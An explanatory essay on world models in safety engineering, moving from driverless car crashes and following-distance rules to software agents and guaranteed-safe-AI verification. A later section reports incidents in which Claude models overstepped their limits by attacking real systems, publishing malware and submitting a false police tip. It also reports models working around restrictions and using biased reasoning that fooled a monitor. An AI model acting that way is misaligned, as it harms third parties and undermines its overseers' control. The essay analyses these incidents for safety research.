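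This example suggests how competence could reveal knowledge of rare disasters. If the car is allowed to lose up to 0.04, it can misjudge the chance of a wet road by 1 in 100 at the point where it switches. But if braking late on a wet road leads to a loss of 3,000 instead of 3, the same allowance permits an error of only about 1 in 75,000. When the payoff reflects how bad a disaster is, an agent has to know the risk precisely to perform well. A success rate doesn't create this requirement, because it counts every failure the same.

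But to show with 95% confidence that the agent performs this well, testers would need to observe about 225,000 decisions without a disaster. They would then have measured the risk directly and would hardly need the theorem.

The theorem also requires the agent to adapt to changes in every variable that could affect the result, alone and in combination. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal model. If the agent's loss is above zero, weak causal links, perhaps including one that matters once in ten thousand trips, may not show up in its decisions.

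### Hidden states and models that nobody uses

Real agents rarely observe everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result of Richens and colleagues to agents that see only part of the state or choose at random. Random choices make the bound looser. With 50 turns and δ = 0.04, the bound is 0.12 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.047 for a probability of 0.01.

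The extension to partial observation surprisingly applies even if the agent sees nothing. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the ramp as often as it needs to. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely. Because the goals still refer to the hidden states, the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. The result no longer holds if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, because an agent that sees the same thing everywhere can be optimal for such goals without knowing anything about the world.

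The assumption of a finite, unchanging world also matters. The robot's choices reveal its risk of slipping because it can return to exactly the same state repeatedly, with the same risk each time. On a real ramp, the surface wears and the weather changes. If the ramp freezes, the robot's success during the summer is little evidence that its model covers ice.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorems show only that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. Richens and colleagues state that the theorems do not show that the agent uses a model to plan. A table that lists the right button for every question about the ramp contains the same information, but it predicts nothing. An agent with a good model may also plan so badly that its choices do not reveal the model.

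Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a model. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment on a neural network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's internal activity represented where the pieces were. When researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed as if the pieces had moved, even for board positions outside the range of its training data. This is good evidence that the network used the representation, but a representation of the board is less than a model of what each move will lead to.

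Richens and colleagues suggest extracting models from capable agents to make those agents safer, for example by checking their plans. But a model extracted from an agent's choices on goals of limited depth would assign zero probability to sufficiently rare accidents, so a check based on it would approve plans that risk them.

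## Driverless cars and the limits set on where they drive

Developers who cannot make a world model accurate everywhere can restrict the agent to places where the model is good enough. For driverless cars, engineers call this restriction the operational design domain, or operating domain for short. It specifies the roads, area, speeds and weather that the developers designed the system for or that a regulator approved.

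*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes the limits on Uber's test cars. The cars could drive at up to 45 mph (20 m/s) on mapped routes without highways, by day or night, on dry or wet roads, but not in heavy rain or snow. The software would not start away from a mapped route, but the person in the driver's seat had to judge whether the weather was suitable.

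Each limit reduces the precision the car needs. A car that cannot measure its grip has to allow 67 m to stop from 20 m/s if there may be snow on the road, but only about 40 m if its domain excludes snow. After the crash, Uber lowered the top speed for its tests to 25 mph (11 m/s), from which the same car needs 12.5 m to stop when snow is excluded.

A driverless car's permitted domain can exclude roads and weather that can be checked in advance, but not events on the road. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks during tests. The cars were inside their domain then, but their software was not ready for such pedestrians.

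### How far to stay behind another car

Even on an approved road, a car cannot know exactly what other drivers will do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules for this, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

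The rear car's speed is *v* and the front car's is *u*. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

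Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, *ρ* is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 5 m/s² and *B* is 9 m/s². The minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 22.2 = 32 m. The table shows how this distance grows as the assumed range of braking widens around the same midpoint.

| Weakest braking by the rear car | Hardest braking by the front car | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 13 m |
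| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22 m |
| 5 m/s² | 9 m/s² | 32 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| 3 m/s² | 11 m/s² | 66 m |

If every car is 5 m long and keeps the minimum distance, a lane can carry about 1,900 cars an hour with the range in the third row, but only about 1,000 with the range in the last row. If there were no limit on how hard the front car could brake, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these figures, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others. The figures can also differ for wet, icy and snowy roads.

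The rule requires only a limit on what the front car can do, not a prediction of what it will do. If the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car must respond within *ρ* seconds and brake until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the rear car then never hits the front car, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. But if the front car in the 32 m example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 9, its stopping distance is 2.2 m shorter, and the rear car can hit it at about 5 m/s even though it obeys the rule.

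The proof also assumes that the car knows the distance and speed of every vehicle that matters. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. If the vehicle is in the same lane, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² immediately, but if it is on the side of the road, the car can carry on. A sideways error of 5 m, about 3% of the distance, is enough to mistake one case for the other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways errors in lane widths instead of as a share of the distance.

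Missing a vehicle altogether is worse. They aim for at most one dangerous perception error in a billion hours, a rate nobody could confirm by testing a single system. So they propose three systems that use different sensors and decide by majority. Suppose that in any hour each system has a probability of at most *p* of a dangerous miss, and at most *p* of a dangerous false alarm. If two systems make the same kind of error together at most *c* times as often as they would independently, the majority errs with a probability of at most 6*cp*² per hour. If *p* is 1 in 100,000 and *c* is 1, this limit is 0.6 in a billion, and each system needs only about 100,000 hours of test data.

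The weak point is *c*. If fog made two systems fail together 1,000 times as often as independence would predict, the limit would be 1,000 times higher. They would still fail together only about once in 10 million hours, so 100,000 hours of data would probably not reveal the problem. The case for independence therefore has to rest on knowledge of the sensors. Radar, for example, works in bad weather but can mistake harmless metal objects for obstacles, while a camera is less likely to make that mistake but works poorly in bad weather.

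### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Uber's world model combined a detailed map of the route with the objects the car's sensors detected. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It treated "other" objects as stationary.

The model did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, so it could predict a crossing only from their movement. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it also discarded the object's earlier positions, so it no longer had a record of the object moving. It repeatedly reclassified Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

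| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
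| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact and detected an emergency 0.3 seconds later, when the car was about 22 m from her. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², at which the car needed 27 m to stop. It had also made the braking build up gradually, taking 1.4 seconds to reach that limit. If the software could no longer avoid a crash after its one-second delay, Uber had programmed it to slow the car only gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

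A larger allowance for braking error would not have helped, but a lower speed might have. At 25 mph, a 1.2-second warning would have given the car 13 m in which to stop, and it could have stopped in 9 m by braking immediately at 7 m/s². The one-second wait would have used up 11 m of the 13, leaving too little room to stop.

The Volvo's own emergency braking, a less ambitious system than Uber's, would probably have done better. Uber had switched it off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in a separate track test the system also avoided hitting a dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed.

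Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the object was reclassified, and to allow for the possibility that a pedestrian intends to cross anywhere. Both changes fixed structural errors. Uber also removed the one-second wait. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

Uber had relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle what the software could not. She had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for not guarding against such inattention, since people are poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails.

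### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in the lane next to a driverless Cruise car. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) as it pulled over. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from the published investigation.

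Unlike Uber's, this car's world model contained the right objects at first. The car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute and correctly predicted that she would leave its lane before it arrived. Relying on this prediction, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. When she was in front of the Nissan, her predicted path and the Nissan's were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider collisions between other road users. After the Nissan hit her, the car tracked her only intermittently.

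The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane about 6.6 m ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Koopman notes that braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the car sent the braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. A larger margin would have helped, because if the car had stayed at 13.5 mph, it could have stopped in about 6 m despite the delay, assuming a deceleration of 7 m/s².

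Extra distance would not have prevented the dragging. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. It registered a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over. It moved off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before the remote staff had connected to it. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise that she was under the car. The car stopped again because a wheel was slipping. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

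*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that waiting for remote confirmation would have kept the car from dragging the pedestrian. Waiting required a less precise world model than pulling over safely, because the car needed to detect only that it had probably hit a person, not where she was.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the car had behaved as designed. Three weeks after the crash, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit, which left its driverless cars with no operating domain in the state. In the order, which Cruise (2024) describes in a filing to another regulator, the DMV accused the company of not disclosing the dragging.

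### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June of that year. In that analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that several cars had driven into active construction zones, and that a video showed one trying to pass a police car that was holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving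 cars* (2026). Its cars continued to drive on city streets. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* explains that the DMV's restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

The low crash rate is consistent with the ban because Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. The following-distance rule would not have prevented the incidents, because a car alone in a closed lane is at a safe distance from every other car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require the sensors to report cones and police activity, but their formula cannot correct a car that misunderstands what those cones or police mean.

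Such a mistake is also more dangerous at freeway speed. A car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 84 m to stop from 65 mph, nearly seven times as far as from 25 mph. Freeways are where the car has the least time to correct a wrong model, and the DMV removed them from the domain without having to wait for Waymo to improve the model.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

A crash rate is good evidence about events that happen often. Suppose comparable drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over Waymo's 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars had 180, or 82% fewer. Chance typically shifts a count of 180 by about 13, so the true reduction would very likely be between 79% and 85%.

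Deaths are much rarer. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA put the 2023 rate at 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 3.4 per 270 million. If we treat each death as a separate crash, a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 3% chance of no deaths over 270 million miles and a 15% chance of at most one. Waymo could therefore claim with 95% confidence to be safer than average in this respect only if there were no deaths over that distance.

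Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a higher rate of fatal accidents for human drivers, one per million hours, or one per 30 million miles at 30 mph. They conclude that a company would have to drive more than 30 million miles to show that its cars are as safe as human drivers, and 30 billion to show that they are a thousand times safer. Even these distances are too short for 95% confidence, because a fleet that averages one death per 30 million miles has a 37% chance of driving that far without one. The test has to be three times as long.

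| Claim about the rate of deaths | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 1 per 30 million miles | 90 million without a death |
| Below the US average for 2023 | 240 million without a death |
| Below that average, if the true rate is 20% lower | More than 5 billion for an even chance of showing it |
| Below 1 per 30 billion miles | 90 billion without a death |

Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's cars had driven the 11-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Average drivers would cause about 0.007 deaths over that distance, so the lack of earlier deaths was almost no evidence of how likely the cars were to kill someone.

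The distances in the table assume that the software and the domain stay the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of the planning code means counting the miles again from zero. This seems too strict for a small repair, but a new planner may well have failures that the old one lacked. Even many miles on city streets are weak evidence about freeways.

Companies can drive billions of miles in simulation, but they have to show that the simulator is accurate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a simulator that predicts one driving policy's accident rate to within one in a billion. They then consider a new policy that has a 1 in 100 million chance of making an odd manoeuvre, which confuses human drivers and causes an accident. If the old policy never made this manoeuvre, the simulator could have passed every earlier test without modelling how drivers react to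 it.

The result also depends on the comparison group, which Waymo chose for its own analysis. For example, if Waymo's cars had 0.72 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers on the same streets had 4, the cars would have 82% fewer. The reduction would be 76% if sober and attentive drivers had 3, and 64% if the national average, which includes quieter roads, were 2. The average driver on the same streets is a sensible comparison for estimating how many injuries the cars would prevent if they replaced ordinary traffic, but a sober and attentive driver is a better one for judging whether the cars are as safe as a careful person.

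A driverless car's safety record also depends on which crashes are counted. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the Uber car, usually from behind. The Uber car struck something in only two. Counting only those two would make the cars look much safer, but it would omit any other crashes caused by an Uber car braking for an obstacle that was not there.

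## Software agents and guarantees that rest on a world model

Engineers can measure the error in a car's model in metres, because the car has a speed, a position and a braking rate. There are no such quantities for a software agent built on a language model, a neural network that has learned from text to produce text and commands. The agent edits files, fills in web forms and sends messages, and any predictions it makes about the results are implicit in billions of learned numbers. Developers can ask it what a command will do, but its answer may not match the predictions that guide its choices.

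Researchers have not agreed on a measure of error either. Suppose an agent clicks a button on a shopping site. One prediction of the next page gets 200 words of advertising wrong but correctly shows "order placed". Another gets only the order status wrong, showing "saved as draft". The second prediction is far better if error is measured by the number of wrong words, but an agent that relies on it may click again and buy the item twice.

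Feedback helps a software agent with many mistakes, since a mistyped command usually returns an error message. But the agent can also go from a safe state to an irreversible one in a single command, for example by sending an email or publishing a password. A car approaches an obstacle gradually, so its sensors can reveal a braking error before the car reaches it.

### Predicting what a command will do

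In 2024 Ruoyao Wang and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4 the rules of simple text games, the current state and a player's action, and asked it to predict the next state. When the state changed, GPT-4 predicted all of it correctly at most 59.9% of the time. It was better at predicting the direct effects of an action, such as a tap turning on, than what the environment then did by itself, such as a cup filling under the tap. In *Web Agents with World Models* (2025), Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues had language models choose which of two web pages would follow an action, and on average the models did little better than guessing. Agents completed more tasks when a specially trained model first described what each possible action would change on the page. The experiment measured completed tasks, so it gives little evidence of how often such a check prevents harm.

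Current models are several generations newer and should predict much better, although even rare errors still add up over a long task.

Checking predicted outcomes before acting can reduce harm if the check catches the agent's errors. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which ten are harmful, and a check flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. The check stops nine harmful actions and raises about 50 false alarms. But if the agent proposed those ten actions because it mispredicted their effects, a check that uses the same model and information will probably repeat the mistake and may catch far fewer than nine.

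### When a false belief is not the cause

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security exercises. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In its first account, in July, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a false belief that everything the models reached was simulated, because the models kept writing this in their reasoning. The company now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

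If a false belief causes an action, correcting the belief should prevent the action. Anthropic tested this in three of the incidents by restarting the models from points in the original transcripts, in some cases after editing the evidence in front of them. The results differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, partly because the fictional target had the same name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A false belief therefore explains a good part of this case, although the model hardly ever questioned its assumption.
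- An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it had found a complete replica. When it discovered its mistake, it stopped. But in most of the reruns it continued the attack, so the correction may have worked partly by luck.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Stronger evidence that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

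Claude Mythos 5 also responded to signs that a network was real by noting that its next step would work either way. Whether the network was real or simulated affected the harm it could do but not whether it could complete the exercise, just as a gently driven van's arrival time can be predicted without knowing whether the road is wet or dry.

How sure an agent needs to be that it is in a simulation before it attacks depends on how much weight it gives to the harm of attacking a real system. Suppose it values completing the exercise at 1 and attacking a real system at −1,000. The attack is then worthwhile only if the agent is more than 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. An agent that gives the harm no weight will attack however likely the system is to be real, so a better world model will not prevent the attack.

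Anthropic calls the problems it found recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. Biased reasoning makes it harder to tell a bad world model from bad priorities, because the priorities can distort the world model. When Anthropic gave fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 single outputs from the incident, without the earlier history, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that a check should not be given the agent's own account of the situation. One of Anthropic's monitors did read that account, and it would have missed the incident because it accepted the agent's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

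In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. They always wrote first that the environment was simulated, which was true here, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity, which suggests such incidents are rare in the situations the transcripts cover. However, Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

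A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, including Claude submitting forms on real websites when it should not have. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form saying it might have information. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

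Nothing in these accounts suggests that the model misjudged what the form would do. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The safety constraint was incomplete, and the model did not make up for this by treating a false tip as harmful.

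Fortune also reports that Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. An agent that does this has often recognised the restriction, and more accurate predictions could make it better at getting past restrictions.

### Limiting what a wrong prediction can do

Developers can reduce the need for precise predictions by limiting what an action can affect. An agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, can be completely wrong about a command without harming anyone outside, as long as the boundary holds. Developers then need an accurate model of the boundary instead of the world, and the boundary is much smaller to inspect and test. But they can be wrong about the boundary too. Anthropic believes the four attacks would not have happened if the exercises had been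 isolated as intended.

Anthropic afterwards searched its recent internal tests for similar problems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that no model had broken through its sandbox software to reach outside resources. The search found misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

An agent that books travel or answers email has to act outside a sandbox, so its developers limit it with permissions instead. A permission usually covers a group of actions. "Submit a form", for example, covers both signing up for a newsletter and reporting a murder. As with the robot on the landing, a safe rule has to treat the whole group as being as dangerous as its most dangerous action, and either block the group or split it. It is also safer for developers to list what the agent may do than what it must not do, because any action they leave off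 a list of prohibitions is allowed, as it was in the Philadelphia case. Leaving an action off a list of permitted ones only makes the agent less useful.

Mistakes do less harm when they can be undone. An agent can save a message as a draft, move a file to an archive instead of deleting it, or work on a copy of a database. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week, 1% of them are mistakes, and 20 are irreversible. If mistakes are equally common among those 20, the agent makes ten mistakes a week but an irreversible one only every five weeks. If a person confirms each irreversible action and catches four mistakes in five, one gets through about every 25 weeks. Asking about all 1,000 actions would add little protection, and the person would probably start approving them without reading.

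The agent, or the software that controls it, still has to identify the 20 irreversible actions. Deleting a file is reversible if a backup ran last night, but not if the backup has been failing for a month. Predicting whether a deletion can be undone is much easier than predicting everything that might follow from it, but the prediction has to be right. Someone must also notice a mistake while it can still be undone. The Philadelphia model submitted its tip on 18 July, and the police learned of it in October, when Anthropic told them.

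A monitor can also block an action just before it happens. Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks attempts to probe or leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Anthropic's September assessment, its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, and a separate classifier in its coding product would have stopped two of the three main incidents. However, Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it tested the new monitors, so the next unexpected failure will be a harder test.

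### Guaranteed safe AI

Sandboxes and monitors reduce risk but do not establish how much remains. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. It argues that testing alone cannot provide one, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions change after deployment. The proposed approach has three components.

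The world model describes the possible results of each output of the AI system. It is separate from whatever model is implicit in the AI, so people can inspect it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator learned from data ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and above them are models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics. A specification that holds in every possible world ranks highest, because it needs no world model.

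The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. For a drone, it might be a region the drone must not leave. For a general assistant, designers might want to forbid harm, but "harm" has disputed edge cases and depends on many facts about the world. They can choose a simpler rule instead, but a strong planner may satisfy the rule without achieving what the designers intended. For example, if the rule forbids deleting files, an agent could free up space by overwriting them with blanks.

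The verifier shows that the AI system, or a particular output, meets the specification in the world model. The strongest result is a proof that violations are impossible or that their probability is below a stated limit. Weaker verifiers search for violations and can measure how much of the range of possibilities remains unchecked. A person can rely on a long proof without understanding it, because a short program can check every step.

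The resulting guarantee covers the AI system's behaviour in the model. Applying it to reality requires a further premise about the model's accuracy. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, so a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound falls to about 90% after 1,000 steps.

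### Overestimating effects

A model can avoid this decline if it errs only on the safe side. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask for a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimates the range of possible outcomes. Like any sound abstraction, such a model must include the outcome that occurs but need not predict it.

Suppose an agent tidies a shared drive, and the specification is that it must never delete the only copy of a file. The world model has to contain the files that each command could delete and any copies elsewhere. If the designers do not know whether a command also affects linked folders, they should assume that it does. The verifier may then reject a harmless command, but a command that passes is safe either way. If they assumed that it does not, the agent could tidy more, but the safety proof might not hold.

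Dalrymple and colleagues hold that how detailed a world model must be depends on the specification and the context of use, and this example also shows why. The model can leave out what the files contain, because the specification concerns only whether copies exist. If the specification instead required the agent not to delay anyone's work, the model would also have to cover who needs which file and when.

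### Bounding harm when several theories fit the data

Designers often cannot be sure that any single world model covers everything. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a check that uses many world models, called theories. Each theory has a prior probability, which the check updates as data arrive. Before each action, the check calculates an upper bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

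For example, suppose an agent proposes to delete an old database, and four theories about what the database is for fit the data.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that deletion causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 60% | 0.1% |
| Someone keeps it for reference | 30% | 0.5% |
| A monthly report reads it | 8% | 20% |
| The payroll system depends on it | 2% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is 3.6%, but if the payroll theory is true, the chance is 90%. The check therefore uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. It goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the running total, including its own. The monthly report theory's share of the running total is 8/98, or 8.2%, and the payroll theory's is 2/100, or 2%. With *α* = 10%, the check keeps only the first two theories and sets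 the limit on the chance of harm at 0.5%. With *α* = 5%, it also keeps the report theory, and the limit rises to 20%. With *α* = 1%, it keeps all four, and the limit is 90%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if

*α* < *δ* × prior probability of the true theory

then, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the true chance of harm never exceeds the limit at any time. The proof relies on the fact that evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below *δ* times its prior is at most *δ*. If it stays above that level, it also stays above *α*, so the check never discards the true theory, and the limit is at least as high as that theory's own prediction.

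The theorem does not require the data to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions influence what it observes next. But the theories must form a list, which may be infinite, and the true one must be on it with a prior probability above zero. The guarantee therefore does not cover a structural error that all the theories share. Each theory must also give a probability of harm for the proposed action, and the check must calculate the updated probabilities exactly, which is usually impossible for a large class of theories.

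Nobody knows in advance which theory is true, so *α* has to be small enough for any theory that might be true. If each of the four theories had a prior of 25% and the designers chose *δ* = 5%, *α* would have to be below 1.25%, and the agent could not delete the database unless the designers were willing to accept a 90% chance of harm. With a million equally likely theories, *α* would have to be below 1 in 20 million.

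A simpler result applies to independent data from a fixed source and needs no *α*. One multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts and picks the theory with the highest product, here the payroll theory. After enough data, that theory's prediction is always at least as high as the true chance of harm, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

### What the caution costs

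Bengio and colleagues tested these checks in a small simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps and learned about their rewards as it went. If a reward exceeded a threshold, an explosion ended the game, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, and the researchers ran 10,000 games with each check.

With *α* close to zero, the check blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With *α* close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler check that used the average chance of harm over all theories. In this game the theorem guarantees nothing unless *α* is below 1/1,024, and with *α* that low the agent can probably do very little.

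An agent that can edit files may be able to change the record of harm. One theory might predict when harm happens, and another might predict when the system records it. As long as the records are accurate, the data fit both theories equally well. With a small enough *α*, the check keeps both, and if the first theory counts tampering as harm, the agent would tend to avoid tampering even once. Bengio and colleagues mention this as a possibility but did not test it.

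The paper lists six open problems, including how to limit excess caution, how to find the most pessimistic plausible theory quickly, and how to correct for errors in the neural network that would estimate the probabilities. An agent could learn to exploit those errors, as other planners exploit errors in their models.

### Objections and replies

People are the hardest part of the world to model, and software agents constantly deal with them. An accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a highly capable AI that nobody could easily inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can list what a person might do without predicting what they will do, and the verifier can then check every possibility. This works if the specification can be met whatever people do, such as "the agent never sends a customer's data to anyone else". It works less well for a specification like "no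 email leads to harm", because a person could respond to almost any email by doing something harmful, so the agent would be unable to send any.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a system that screens DNA orders and rejects any sequence that could help to make a pathogen. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to judge whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They propose learning those facts from data and allowing for the remaining uncertainty. The guarantee then depends on biological data, which may be missing for the unusual sequences that matter most.

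A broader objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but keeps it true. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. But such an AI has to predict only the results of the plan it chooses. A verifier has to cover everything relevant that could go wrong, including rare accidents that a model extracted from the AI could leave out.

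Proponents of guarantees that rest on a world model also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They are right, and this is an advantage because regulators and outside experts can challenge assumptions they can read. However, some approaches assume much less than others. For example, keeping a backup of a database requires far fewer assumptions than proving that no agent will ever damage it.

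A proof about the wrong model can also give false confidence. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had left out. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending verification to the hardware, monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup system if such signs appear. They also suggest approving an AI system only for a limited time, which shortens the period the proof must cover. Like other feedback, monitoring comes too late if the first sign of an error is an irreversible action.

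### The research programmes

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do. The plan included tools that let experts write world models and specifications together, machine learning to help build and verify them, and trials in areas such as electricity grids and supply chains. Such areas are promising places to start because engineers already have good models of many of the components and can state numerical limits.

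LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, aims to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing its own goals. Such an AI could estimate the risk of another agent's actions. The check with many theories outlines mathematically how this AI might work, but later research would still have to construct the theories and define harm.

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do much of the expert work of writing proofs. AI systems have since become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the verifier is now less of an obstacle. For an agent with access to people's accounts and the open web, it is harder to write a specification that captures what people want to prevent and a world model that includes every way it could happen.
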